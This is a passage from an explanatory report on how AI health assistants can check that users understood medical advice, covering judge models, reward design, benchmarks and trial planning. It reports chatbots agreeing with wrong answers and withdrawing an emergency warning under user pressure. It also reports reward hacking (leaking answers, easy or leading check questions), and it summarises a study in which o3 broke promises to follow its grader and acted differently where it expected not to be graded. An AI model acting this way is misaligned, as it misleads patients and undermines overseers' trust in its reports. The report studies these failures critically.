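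Jang and colleagues set a harder task, in which simulated patients answered open questions about their discharge plans. Three physicians and a judge model, Google's Gemma 4, marked 119 answers as correct, partly correct or incorrect. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.82 between physicians and 0.62 between the judge and the physicians, so the judge was a worse substitute for a physician than a second physician would have been.

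The judge was also unreliable at identifying harmful advice from the explaining models. Of the 35 claims it called harmful, a majority of the physicians agreed on only 17. In many of the other cases, they saw the same flaw but considered it less than ideal rather than harmful. They also rated as harmful 4 of 30 claims that the judge had called appropriate. An assistant with a judge like this would raise many false alarms and still miss some real dangers.

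PaniniQA sometimes marked down correct answers and accepted wrong ones. A reviewer with medical training judged 86.4 per cent of the chatbot's 192 responses to testers' answers factually correct, which leaves about 26 that were not. When one tester correctly said that a treatment had lowered his blood pressure and improved his breathing, the chatbot told him he was only partly right.

Accepting a wrong answer is usually worse. In another conversation, the instructions listed guaifenesin for an airway stent and nifedipine, a blood pressure drug. When the chatbot asked what treated a low heart rate and high blood pressure, the tester named both drugs. The chatbot replied that this was correct, then explained that guaifenesin was for the stent. Cai and colleagues present the reply as helpful, and the explanation is right, but a patient who stops reading at "correct" will not learn of her mistake.

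A third tester, asked whether to keep taking losartan, answered "no, changed to lasix". The instructions were to stop losartan and, separately, to change the dose of Lasix, so the tester seems to have thought that Lasix had replaced losartan, much like the man with diabetes. The chatbot said only that the answer was correct.

These may have been simple marking errors, but language models also tend to agree with users (sycophancy). Training on users' ratings can make this worse because people like to hear that they are right. Developers can reduce the risk by using a separate judge model that sees only the list of points and the user's answer, and by having it mark every point before the assistant replies. They should also test the judge on wrong answers that sound confident, such as "My pharmacist says with meals is fine."

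### False alarms

How far an assistant can trust its judge depends on the share of users who have misunderstood. Suppose the judge flags 80 per cent of misunderstandings (its sensitivity) and passes 90 per cent of correct answers (its specificity). The table applies these illustrative figures to 1,000 users.

| | 30% misunderstand | 5% misunderstand |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstandings flagged | 240 of 300 | 40 of 50 |
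| Correct answers wrongly flagged | 70 of 700 | 95 of 950 |
| Share of flags that are right | 77% | 30% |
| Misunderstandings missed | 60 | 10 |

If only 5 per cent of users have misunderstood, seven in ten of the users the assistant corrects had already understood. Some of them will be annoyed, and some may abandon a correct understanding. This is another reason not to check simple advice that nearly everyone understands.

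When misunderstanding is rare, a developer gains more from reducing false alarms than from catching more mistakes. With 5 per cent of users mistaken, raising sensitivity from 80 to 95 per cent would increase the share of flags that are correct only from 30 to 33 per cent. Raising specificity from 90 to 98 per cent instead would increase it to 68 per cent.

The assistant could also ask everyone it has flagged a second question in a different form. If errors on the two questions were unrelated, 77 per cent of those flagged twice would really have misunderstood, but the assistant would miss eight more of the original 50 users who had misunderstood. In practice the errors will often be related, because a judge that misreads a user's English once may well do so again.

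The assistant should warn the user about a dangerous contradiction after the first flag, because the warning may prevent serious harm and takes only a few seconds to read if the user was right.

### Correcting the user and knowing when to stop

The assistant may be wrong whenever it flags an answer, so its correction should make sense even to a user who was right. It can tell the woman, "You mentioned waiting until Friday. If the redness crosses the line, please come back the same day, because the drug may not be working." This gives her the instruction and the reason without telling her she was wrong.

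The assistant should correct only what was wrong, as the designers of the animated nurse learned from their testers. Zhang and colleagues prefer to give hints because they expect people to learn more by working out the answer. Hints may suit a user who wants to understand her illness, but the assistant should state doses and warning signs plainly so that nobody has to guess them.

The assistant then has to ask again, but with a question that makes the woman apply the advice, because the right answer to the first question is now on the screen. It might ask what she would do if she noticed on Wednesday evening that the redness had passed the line. If she replies that she had understood all along, the assistant should compare her original words with the list again, since it may have misread her. But it should not accept a dangerous plan just because she objects.

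A sensible limit for an assistant would be one correction for most advice and two when a mistake could cause serious harm. In the two consent studies described earlier that reported each attempt, 72 and 81 per cent of people who failed the first check passed the second, though hearing the same questions again may have helped some of them. The animated nurse called for human help after a second failure, and the hospital pharmacy programme allowed two further checks.

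After that, more questions are likely to wear the user out, and the assistant should try something else, such as a short summary that she can show to a relative, with the unresolved point first. But she has already misread the written advice, perhaps more than once, so if the stakes are high she also needs to talk to a person.

The animated nurse could alert hospital staff, but a general-purpose assistant usually cannot. It can instead suggest someone the user can reach, such as a pharmacist for a question about doses, and draft the question: "I'm meant to take these three times a day. What times would you suggest?" In the meantime, it should keep answering the user's other questions but wait to act on any irreversible instruction whose consequences the user still misunderstands.

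## Training a model to check understanding

A developer can get an assistant to check users' understanding by instructing it to, adding a separate program that triggers the check, or training the model to do it. Training could use thousands of practice conversations to teach the model when a question is worth asking. But ordinary training may discourage such questions, and rewarding the model for users' understanding can teach it to produce answers that pass the check rather than understanding.

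### Why assistants tend to answer and stop

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then train it to imitate example conversations (supervised fine-tuning). Preference training comes next. People or another model compare two replies to the same message, and training makes replies like the preferred one more likely. Developers often do this with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries various replies, each reply gets a score (the reward), and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common.

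Suppose a rater compares two replies to the woman with the skin infection. Both explain how to take the capsules, but one also asks what times she will take them tomorrow. The rater sees the extra question but not the mistake her answer would reveal. *The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) argues that rewards for single replies penalize questions whose value appears only several turns later. This argument is strongest for questions that delay the answer. Raters may mind a check less when it follows complete advice.

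Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, looked for such an effect. They took conversations in which a person supported, taught or tried to persuade someone, and had language models write that person's next message. They counted clarifying questions, follow-up questions and acknowledgements such as "I see". On average, the models' messages were 77.5 per cent less likely than the human ones to contain one of these. In the emotional support conversations, 28 per cent of the human supporters' messages contained a follow-up question, compared with 11 per cent of GPT-3.5's.

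The researchers also trained an open model, Mistral 7B, and tested it at intervals. Supervised fine-tuning made no clear difference, but the longer preference training went on, the less often the model asked questions or gave acknowledgements where people had. A likely reason is that only 13.8 per cent of the preferred answers in the training data contained a question, compared with 18.4 per cent of the rejected ones.

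Preference training seems to have worsened the timing of these moves more than it reduced their number. After it, Mistral asked follow-up questions in 16 per cent of messages, down from 20, but gave acknowledgements in 19 per cent, up from 12. In another family of models, the overall rate of these moves fell by 7 to 12 per cent, depending on the training method.

Newer models still rarely ask clarifying questions. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) found in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* that more than half of 5,000 real requests to a commercial assistant lacked important information. The models they tested asked for the missing information in fewer than 11 per cent of those cases, and larger models did no better. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025) reports that ten models also tended to answer too early.

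Asking few clarifying questions is not a fault in itself. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI assistants sought clarification in 2 per cent of their messages in chat logs, and that people playing the assistant in a comparison set did so no more often. But users had to correct a misunderstanding in 18 per cent of their messages to AI assistants, compared with 3 per cent of their messages to people playing the assistant.

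All these studies concern whether the assistant has understood the user, so they are only indirect evidence about how training affects comprehension checks, which test whether the user has understood the assistant.

### Rewarding the whole conversation

If the benefit of a question appears later, the reward has to take in what happens later. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, do this by simulation. For each reply the model might give, a second language model plays the user and continues the conversation for a turn or more. The reward is the average score of these imagined continuations, which has three parts:

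reward = success at the task − a penalty for length + a judge model's rating of how engaging the conversation was

If the assistant only explains the capsules to the woman, the simulated conversation may end with her planning to take two of them close together. If it also asks when she will take them, she reveals the mistake and the assistant corrects it. The correction raises the conversation's score, which rewards the assistant for asking.

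Wu and colleagues tested their trained model with 201 people, who each wrote a document with it or with one of two untrained versions. Users of the trained model were 17.6 per cent more satisfied and took 10.4 per cent less time than users of the plain untrained version. The study shows that training with simulated users can produce questions that real users like, but it did not test comprehension.

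The trained model also asked more needless questions. On a separate set of questions, it asked for clarification on 53 per cent of the ambiguous ones, up from 16 per cent before training, and on 28 per cent of the clear ones, up from 10 per cent. If one user request in ten were ambiguous, more than four in five of its requests for clarification would be unnecessary. The reward for engagement may be part of the cause, because asking questions can increase that reward even when the questions don't help.

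### NoteAid-Chatbot

*Chatbot To Help Patients Understand Their Health* describes NoteAid-Chatbot, which is designed to teach patients what is in their hospital discharge notes. This system is closer to the present problem because its reward is a measure of understanding. It uses a small version of Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

The researchers first had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, invent 10,000 discharge notes. For each note, the model also wrote a multiple-choice test and a conversation in which an educator taught a patient. The researchers then trained the chatbot to imitate the conversations for 8,000 of the notes.

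For reinforcement learning, the researchers used notes from the remaining 2,000. The chatbot discussed a note with a simulated patient, also played by GPT-4o-mini, which then took the test. The reward was the share of questions the simulated patient got right:

*R* = (number of correct answers) ÷ (number of questions)

Seven correct answers out of ten would earn a score of 0.7. Nobody scored the chatbot's individual messages, so training could reinforce any approach that raised the final score. Each stage took about two hours or less on four graphics processors, not counting failed attempts, so computing power is not a major obstacle to training a small model this way.

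During reinforcement learning, the simulated patient's scores rose and the chatbot's replies became shorter. The replies also became easier to read, but mostly in the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, which lowered their reading level from American grade 10.8 to 7.6. Reinforcement learning lowered it only to 7.2. The chatbot beat larger models, including GPT-4.1, on coverage of medical topics and on conversational skill. However, both measures divided the score by a function of length, which favours a model that has learned to be brief. According to the paper, some conversational skills weakened during reinforcement learning.

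The test on people included only thirteen students. Each spent 15 minutes learning about a real discharge note by text chat and then answered eight to ten quiz questions.

| Teacher | Students | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Person without expertise | 5 | 65.0% |
| NoteAid-Chatbot | 4 | 71.9% |
| Expert | 4 | 75.0% |

The paper concludes that the chatbot did better than non-experts, but the difference was less than one test question, and the groups were too small for a significance test. No student used the chatbot as it was before reinforcement learning, so the experiment can't show whether rewarding comprehension helped people.

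The chatbot also did not clearly learn to check understanding. Its published replies end with questions such as "Got that covered?" and "does that sound right to you?", which a patient can answer with a yes. The reward did little to encourage better checks, because GPT-4o-mini, which played the patient, can usually understand a short plain message, so a check would rarely find a misunderstanding. To learn when checking helps, a model needs to practise on simulated users who make human mistakes, such as reading "three times a day" as "with meals".

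A simulated user may have to be trained to act confused, rather than just told to. *StudentSim* (2026) describes a chess tutor whose reward depended on how a simulated student moved after reading its advice. When GPT-5.4 played the student by following a written instruction, the tutor became less accurate than one with no reinforcement learning. A simulator trained for the role produced a better tutor. This was a small demonstration limited to chess, but it shows that a poor simulated learner can make a model worse.

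### How a comprehension reward goes wrong

Giving learners the answers is often the easiest way to raise their test scores. *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues, 2025) describes training a model to tutor a simulated student on a mathematics problem. The student then tried the same problem with the conversation still in view. The reward was the student's success, minus a penalty if judge models found that the tutor had given away the solution or taught badly.

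| Tutor | Gain in student's success (percentage points) | Conversations that gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| Trained with no penalty | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| Trained with a penalty of 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| Trained with a penalty of 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

With no penalty, the tutor tripled the student's gain, largely by giving away the answer. Larger penalties made the tutor do this less, but the measured gain also shrank.

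An assistant that gives advice is in a different position, because the woman needs to know how to space her capsules and it would be wrong to make her work it out unaided. The equivalent mistake is to state the answer just before asking for it. If the assistant wrote "So that's half past nine, half past four and half past eleven" and then asked when she will take them, she could pass the check by repeating those times, without showing how she had understood the original advice.

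A model may also teach only what the test covers. NoteAid-Chatbot was at risk of this from the start, because the instruction for generating its practice conversations included the test questions and required the educator to go through them. If no question covers mixing the antibiotic with a blood thinner, the model gets no reward for mentioning it and may score higher by leaving it out.

If the reward depends on how many users pass the assistant's own check, the model can learn to ask easy questions. Nearly everyone will know that the woman takes three capsules a day, but far fewer will space them correctly. A model rewarded for passes will more often ask about the number of capsules, although only the question about spacing reveals the mistake that matters.

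The model can also lead users to a passing answer. In one failure, NoteAid-Chatbot asked a simulated patient why methotrexate was missing from the note despite an earlier prescription. The note mentioned methadone, a quite different drug, but not methotrexate. The simulated patient still replied that it thought the methotrexate had been stopped because of side effects. A model trained with a simulated patient this agreeable may learn to ask leading questions.

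### Learning to please the grader

A model might learn these tricks separately, or it might learn the more general habit of working out which outputs the grader (the automated process that scores them) will reward. As long as the grader measured understanding well, an assistant with this habit would behave just like one that aims at users' understanding.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell the two apart. The researchers trained one copy of a model on invented documents saying that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and a second copy on documents saying the reverse. They then gave both copies a coding task that the model could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. If a model follows the grader, changing what it has learned about the grader should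 change what it does.

They applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. An earlier version broke its promise 40 per cent of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing, and 24 per cent when they said it rewarded honesty. For the late version, the figures were 87 and 9 per cent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. On coding-style tasks, the model also sided with the grader more often as training went on.

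The experiments did not involve comprehension checks, and publicly released models also have safety training, so the figures do not predict how an assistant would treat users. But they make it plausible that an assistant trained to earn high comprehension scores would check carefully in conversations that resembled its training, and carelessly where it predicted that it would not be graded. Training on more varied conversations may not fix this. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that correctly predicts how it will be graded gets high rewards in every training environment, so training cannot penalize its strategy.

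### A better reward

Tricks that involve the check are much less useful to the assistant if the check does not determine the reward. The developer can instead base the reward on a separate test of the simulated user, with application questions that the assistant never sees, such as the one about the missed capsule.

Macina and colleagues built a mathematics tutor, EDUARDO, on this principle. After the conversation, the simulated student tries a new version of the problem with the tutor's messages hidden, so it can use only what it wrote itself. The reward is based on the share of the possible improvement that it achieved:

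gain = (score after − score before) ÷ (1 − score before)

A student who goes from a baseline of 40 per cent to 70 per cent has made half of the possible improvement, a gain of 0.5. NoteAid-Chatbot's reward had no baseline, so it also gave credit for questions the simulated patient could have answered without any teaching. For a comprehension check, the developer should take the baseline score after the user has read the advice but before the check, so that the reward measures what the check added.

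Hiding the tutor's words did not stop it from giving away solutions. A version that Macina and colleagues trained without explicit rules still did so in 61 per cent of conversations. This no longer improved the student's score, but nothing in the training discouraged it. The full system therefore penalizes any conversation in which the tutor gives away the solution, says something false or confirms a student's mistake. An assistant that gives advice should not have the first penalty, but it needs the other two and a penalty for questions that contain their own answers.

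Delayed tests would help with forgetting, but they are hard to simulate because a language model does not forget over time as people do. The developer can hide the conversation from the model before the test, but only real people can show what users remember days later. Following up with real users is slow and many will not reply, so it is more useful for occasional checks that the reward still tracks understanding than for scoring every practice conversation.

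If training includes no test after the conversation, a model may drop habits that help users only later. EDUARDO more than doubled how often it pressed students to justify their reasoning, but it stopped withdrawing help gradually and setting independent work, because the benefits of both came after the conversation had ended. An assistant might similarly stop suggesting that the woman write her times on the box.

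The reward also has to discourage needless checks. In Zhang and colleagues' 2026 method, a question that uncovers nothing new scores below the average for that point in the conversation. Their model obtained missing information for more than 88 per cent of vague requests without asking too many questions about complete ones. *PEARL* (2026), another system for training tutors, includes a penalty for the number of turns.

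A fixed penalty for each check makes checks rarer, but it does not direct them to advice that could do serious harm. A reward that subtracts both the user's time and the expected harm would, in line with the earlier rule for deciding when to check. It would favour a check on the father's question about his daughter's medicine, but not on the question about the vitamin tablet. The practice conversations must include plenty of low-risk questions like the latter, because a model trained only on discharge notes cannot learn when not to check.

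Users' ratings would be a poor substitute for all this. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing earbuds. Half of them first answered two questions about their preferences. This group was more satisfied than the other, but spent less time reviewing the recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including ones that broke a stated requirement. They were especially likely to accept errors in aspects the assistant had asked about. These questions came before the advice, and asking people to restate the advice might make them more careful. But a model trained on ratings could learn to ask questions that merely make users feel understood.

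### Instructions and separate programs

A written instruction takes minutes to add, but it tends to produce too many questions. In the 2023 study by Shaikh and colleagues, telling GPT-3.5 to clarify and follow up raised the share of its messages with a follow-up question from 11 to 42 per cent, well above the human supporters' 28 per cent. The instruction did not improve the timing of clarifying questions. When Wu and colleagues tried an instruction, one participant complained that the assistant "asked me the same questions over and over". Their figures imply that users took about 6 per cent longer with the instruction than without it. Zhang and colleagues used a much newer model and found that training did better than an instruction on all their measures.

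These instructions gave general encouragement to ask. A narrower one, such as "When you give a dose to take more than once a day, ask what times the user will take it", leaves the model less to judge and might work considerably better.

A separate program can decide when to add the instruction. In their study of chat logs, Shaikh and colleagues trained a small model to predict from a user's message whether the conversation was likely to go wrong, and told the assistant to ask a question only when the small model predicted that it would. This raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score to 54 per cent on a test where unaided models averaged 23. The result overstates how well the method works, because the test consisted of cases that similar predictors had already got right. The predictor was only slightly better than chance, scoring 0.61 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

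Deciding when to check comprehension should be easier, because the program does not have to predict what the user will say. It can search the assistant's finished answer for a dose, a deadline or an irreversible step. The developer can see why the program triggered a check and change the rule the same day. If the program runs on fixed rules, it also isn't trained on a reward, so it can't learn to exploit one.

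Most developers should therefore start by using a program to decide when to check and giving the model a specific instruction on what to ask. Fixed rules will handle some situations badly, such as when a nurse has already shown that she understands the dose, or when a user's vague answer needs a second question. Training could help with these, but only once the developer has a hidden test and simulated users who misunderstand advice in the ways real people do.

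## Testing whether the check works

A developer should test a comprehension check in three stages, starting with the cheapest. Automated tests can establish whether the assistant asks at the right moments and detects wrong answers. Tests with simulated users can reveal where longer conversations go wrong. Only a randomized trial with people can show whether the check reduces users' mistakes.

### Automated tests

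The test set needs matched pairs of conversations, one that calls for a check and one that doesn't. If the father asks how to measure his daughter's medicine, the assistant should check that he has understood. If he asks whether the medicine comes in another flavour, it should just answer. Without such pairs, an assistant could score well by checking whenever a message mentions medicine. The developer should also report results for the two kinds of conversation separately, because an assistant that checks everyone would get full marks on half the test.

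The developer can test whether the assistant catches misunderstandings by giving it restatements known to be wrong. For each piece of advice, the test might include a wrong restatement in fluent English and a correct one in clumsy English, so that the assistant can't pass by rewarding good prose. With 400 wrong restatements, a measured detection rate of 80 per cent would be accurate to within about four percentage points.

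Some of the scripted users should also resist correction. *SIM-UT* (2026), a test framework for medical triage chatbots, describes a chatbot that correctly told a simulated user to seek emergency care, then withdrew its warning when the user played down the symptom without adding any clinical information. An assistant that does the same could accept the woman's plan to wait until Friday if she said the redness was probably nothing.

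Current health benchmarks measure little of this. OpenAI released the best known, HealthBench, in 2025. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 marking criteria for its 5,000 conversations. The criteria cover seven themes, such as emergency referrals, and five aspects of quality, such as accuracy. No theme or aspect is specifically about whether the user has understood. Some criteria may reward a comprehension check, but no separate score is published for them. HealthBench also marks only a single reply, so it cannot test whether an assistant notices and corrects a user's wrong restatement.

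An assistant could get a high total score on HealthBench without ever checking that users have understood, because points for one criterion can make up for points lost on another.

HealthBench Professional, a successor to HealthBench, uses clinicians' questions instead of patients'. *Cura 1T* (2026) reports that the open model Kimi K2.6 scored 50.3 per cent on it, and 22.2 per cent on the hardest 1,000 conversations in the original. Cura 1T, a model trained for health care, scored 66.2 and 36.8 per cent. Kimi lost most of its points through omissions, which a check against its own answer would not catch.

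The gap extends beyond HealthBench. *InclusionMed* (2026) screened 388 candidate benchmarks, kept four and added one of its own. None of the five mainly concerns the needs of patients and the public. The paper dropped HealthBench because that benchmark did not distinguish well enough between models.

Two benchmarks that simulate patient education come closer. In *Rethinking Patient Education as Multi-turn Multi-modal Interaction* (Yao, Tang and colleagues, 2026), models explain X-rays and other scans to simulated patients. One score combines the structure of the visit, coverage of planned topics and use of teach-back. GPT-5.1 scored 0.87 out of 1, the highest of 13 models, and the weakest scored 0.37. But the procedure required teach-back, so these scores don't measure whether or when a model would choose to check understanding.

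The other is DischargeBench, in which Jang and colleagues told models to confirm the patient's understanding after each important point. GPT-5.5 did best of eight models, but it covered only 70 per cent of the discharge topics, weighted by importance, and its simulated patients scored 0.72 out of 1 for comprehension. A developer could run the benchmark with and without the instruction to check, which would at least show whether it changes the scores.

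Some benchmarks could even discourage checking. The marking guide for *PatientAgentBench* rewards short replies, little repetition and asking one question at a time. The last of these suits a good check, but an assistant that explains a dose again after the user answers wrongly might lose marks for repetition.

### Measuring fidelity from transcripts

Clinicians often do less teach-back than they believe, and an assistant may likewise skip steps that its developer intended. If a language model could recognize teach-back in a transcript, checking whether it was done as intended would take much less work.

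Early results are modest. Chen, Tran and colleagues, in *Enhancing Automated Health Literacy Feedback*, trained two small models on 105 extracts from conversations between nurses and children's carers. They compared the models' ratings of nine new conversations with experts' ratings. The better model agreed with the experts about teach-back in five of the nine, up from one before this training. With so few conversations, its true rate of agreement could be from about 21 to 86 per cent.

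One of the nine conversations also raises doubts about the standard. The trained model and the experts both gave the clinician credit for teach-back, in the model's case because the clinician had asked the family to repeat the information. The earlier version had explained why a request to repeat instructions is not enough, but its rating counted as a disagreement with the experts. A better measure would record each step separately, as UnityPoint's observation form does, and note whether patients used their own words.

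Transcribing speech adds further errors. *Accuracy of large language model transcription of simulated physician-patient verbal interactions* (Nolan and Burke, 2026) checked transcripts for missing words, altered words, and speech assigned to the wrong person. If software attributes a nurse's summary to the patient, the patient will seem to have restated the advice. Typed conversations with an assistant need no transcription, so fidelity should be easier to measure there than in a clinic.

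### Simulated users who know too much

In testing, as in training, simulated users need to make human mistakes, but the model playing the user usually knows the right answer.

Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Patient-Centric Communication*, compared GPT-4 with 96 people who had read hospital discharge summaries and answered questions about them. When told to answer as someone without a college degree, GPT-4 matched that group's answers 72 per cent of the time. The figure for people with a degree was 88 per cent. Each of the four summaries had only eight factual questions, so the difference is about five answers out of 32. Results for other descriptions were erratic, and GPT-4 matched men's answers 97 per cent of the time but women's only 44 per cent.

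Knowledge can affect a simulated user's behaviour even when the model denies having it. In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026), researchers told models to play people who had never heard of a product, such as the supplement psyllium husk. When asked, the simulated people never claimed to know it. But they rated real products with good reputations 0.32 points higher, on a seven-point scale, than invented ones with similar names. The effect is small, and without a human comparison group the researchers can't rule out that real people would also prefer the real names. The result is still a reason not to test a simulated user by asking what it knows.

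Longer conversations seem to make the problem worse. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, 2026) studied simulated schoolchildren who were supposed to hold particular misconceptions. The study took moments when a simulated child had shown too much knowledge and gave models the teacher's question again. For subtraction, the model that had played the children repeated the lapse 62 per cent of the time when given only the question, and 70 to 90 per cent when also given the earlier conversation. These figures overstate how often lapses happen in general, because the study chose cases that had already gone wrong. But a comprehension check also takes several turns, and the simulated user may reach the right answer along the way.

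The most serious problem for testing a check is that simulated users give up their mistakes too easily. Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, gave simulated students a wrong answer to a mathematics problem, then one of three kinds of feedback. It addressed the misconception behind the answer, addressed a different misconception, or just said that the answer was wrong. The researchers measured how selectively the students changed their minds:

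selectivity = *T* − (*M* + *G*) ÷ 2

Here *T*, *M* and *G* are the shares of students who switched to the right answer after relevant, irrelevant and general feedback. For one large model, Llama 3.3, the shares on arithmetic problems were 0.91, 0.89 and 0.73. Its selectivity was only 0.10 because irrelevant feedback worked almost as well as relevant feedback.

Almost any check would seem to work in such a simulation. If the assistant told the simulated woman only that her plan was "not quite right", she would probably space her capsules correctly on the next attempt, whereas a real user might move the wrong capsule.

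Simulated users are also too much alike and too easy to please. *The Average Patient* (2026) reports that, across 17 models, simulated psychiatric patients varied 1.5 to 11 times less than real people with the same total score on a questionnaire. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) found that simulated users write more, make fewer grammatical mistakes and are more easily satisfied than real ones. A judge model that grades their tidy answers accurately may misgrade a real user's reply, such as "ok 3x day w food".

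These differences may hide failures among the people who most need help. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues had real and simulated customers use the same shopping assistant. The assistant's success rates with real and simulated customers differed by an average of 12 percentage points for American speakers of standard English and 20 points for speakers of African American English. Changing only the model that played the customer shifted the success rate by up to nine points.

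In the study of scans, conversations scored slightly higher when the simulated patient had low health literacy than when it had high literacy. Yao and colleagues suggest that this is because models have become good at simplifying. Another possible explanation is that the simulated patients weren't confused enough, since real people with limited literacy misunderstand more.

Better simulators are possible. Do and colleagues trained models on examples of students who changed their minds only for a good reason, which raised selectivity by up to 0.56. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) proposes a second model to judge whether a person of a given background would know a fact, and the simulated user may use the fact only if that person would. A developer could apply the same idea to a planted mistake, using a separate program to keep the belief "take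 it with meals" in place until the assistant said something that contradicted it.

Developers should use simulated users to find faults in a check and compare versions of it, not to estimate how many people it would help. They should first test the simulator with irrelevant corrections, and discard it if those work as well as relevant ones.

### A trial with four groups

Most teach-back trials could not separate the effect of the check from the effect of extra explanation. A randomized trial should be designed to do this, and four groups would be enough.

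| Group | What users get after the advice |
|---|---|
| Advice alone | Nothing more |
| Yes-or-no question | "Do you understand?", with more explanation for anyone who says no |
| Attention control | A second explanation of every point, with no question |
| Teach-back | A question about their plan, a correction if needed, and another question |

The assistant should write its advice before the computer assigns the user to a group, so that the assignment cannot affect the advice. Comparing teach-back with advice alone would then measure the total benefit of the check. Comparing teach-back with the attention control would show whether asking the question is better than explaining again. The yes-or-no group matters because "Do you understand?" is quick and familiar, and a developer needs to know whether a longer check is worth the trouble.

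Teach-back and the second explanation should cover the same points and take about the same time. Matching the times exactly is unrealistic because filling 100 seconds would take about 375 words of extra text, which many people would skim. The researchers should keep the times as close as they can and report any difference.

Researchers could test the check first on volunteers who follow advice about an invented illness, then on real users if the results are promising. The volunteers should include many people with limited literacy and people using a second language, since well-educated volunteers may have too few misunderstandings to correct.

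### What to measure

The main outcome should be consequential errors, meaning mistakes that could cause real harm if the person acted on them. Researchers should define these in advance and test for them with application questions that were not part of the check, such as the one about the missed capsule. Markers should not know which group each person was in.

It is better to test half of each group immediately and the other half three to seven days later than to test everyone twice. Answering questions helps people remember, so the first test would distort the results of the second. With real users, researchers would also have to correct any dangerous mistake they discovered.

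Researchers should also observe what people do, for example by asking volunteers to fill a pill organizer, set reminders on a phone or photograph a measured dose of coloured water. If a check improves people's answers but not how well they do these tasks, they have probably just learned how to answer.

Some users will abandon the conversation when the teach-back question appears, but the researchers should still send them the test and count them in their assigned group. Otherwise the teach-back group would lose its least patient members and look better than it was. The researchers should also ask everyone whether the assistant treated them with respect. Finally, they should report how many people who had understood the advice became less sure or changed a right answer after the assistant mistakenly corrected them.

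Evaluators should break down all of these results by health literacy and language, because an average improvement could hide harm to people whose correct answers the judge model often misclassifies.

### How many people

Suppose half the people who get only advice make a consequential error, and the researchers want to be able to detect a fall to 40 per cent. The usual standard is an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference (the power), with a 5 per cent risk of a false positive. The number needed in each group is

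*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two error rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen risk and power. With rates of 0.5 and 0.4, this gives 7.84 × 0.49 ÷ 0.01, or about 385 people per group and 1,540 in all. If a fifth of them did not complete the test, the trial would need to recruit about 480 per group. Testing half of each group later would double these numbers, if both results had to meet the same standard.

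An average test score needs a different calculation. In the Veterans Affairs trial, *Enhancement of Surgical Informed Consent by Addition of Repeat Back*, the groups differed by 3.2 points with a p-value of 0.03. For 575 patients split evenly, that implies a standard deviation of about 17.7 points. To detect a difference as small as 3.2 points, a new trial would need

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (17.7 ÷ 3.2)² ≈ 480 people per group.

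Comparing teach-back with the attention control may require many more participants. If a second explanation alone cut errors to 45 per cent and teach-back cut them to 40, detecting the difference would take about 1,530 people in each group. Researchers could make these two groups larger than the others. Running the trial online would make samples this large affordable, though observing people's actions would still be expensive.

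It is even harder to test whether the benefit of teach-back differs by literacy. A trial needs about four times as many people to detect that teach-back helps one half of the participants ten points more than the other half as it does to detect a ten-point benefit overall. A trial of ordinary size can reveal a serious problem in one group, but it will usually be too small to rule out a moderate one.

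### What would justify adoption

The strongest case for adopting teach-back would be if users who received it made fewer consequential errors than the attention control group on questions the assistant had not asked, and also performed better on an observed task. An immediate benefit would be enough for advice that people act on at once, such as how to measure a dose, but for warning signs the benefit would have to last for days.

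The size of the benefit matters as well as its statistical significance. If errors fell by ten percentage points, preventing one would take ten checks, or about 17 minutes of users' time at 100 seconds each. But with 385 people per group, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 3 to 17 points, so preventing one error could take anywhere from about 10 to 56 minutes. A developer could accept 56 minutes to prevent an error about a drug dose, but probably not to prevent one about a parking fine.

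If teach-back did no better than a second explanation, the developer should improve the explanation and drop the question. But a result that is not statistically significant would not establish this, because with 385 people per group, a trial that found no difference would still be compatible with a benefit of seven points. To reject teach-back with confidence, the trial would have to rule out any benefit large enough to be worth the time.

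Other results should count against the check even if the average improved. People might get better at restating the advice but not at applying it. People with limited literacy might feel judged or be wrongly corrected more often. Many users might leave when questioned and take their next problem elsewhere, in which case the trial would overstate the long-term benefit. The developer should set limits for these outcomes before seeing the results.

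### After release

A trial covers a few kinds of advice and one version of the assistant, and developers change their models often. They should therefore rerun the automated tests with every new version and keep measuring how well the check works with real users.

The simplest things to record are how often the assistant checks, how many users skip the question, how many get it wrong at first, and how many get it right after a correction. These numbers are easy to misread, since a rising pass rate may mean either that explanations have improved or that the assistant is asking easier questions. It would help to have a separate program occasionally ask a small random sample of users to apply what they were told.

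The developer could also leave out the check in a random 5 per cent of the conversations that would normally include one. If users in that group more often came back with a misunderstanding, such as "I've been taking them with meals", the check probably helps. Leaving it out is reasonable while its benefit is uncertain, but not before an irreversible action. The test would also miss most of the harm, because users rarely report what happened next.

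Privacy limits how much more a developer can learn. A user's restatement may reveal an illness, a drug, a daily routine and a husband's name. Removing names is often not enough, because an unusual combination of details can identify someone. A record of who fails comprehension checks would be sensitive too, since an insurer or a dishonest seller could use it to find people who are easily confused.

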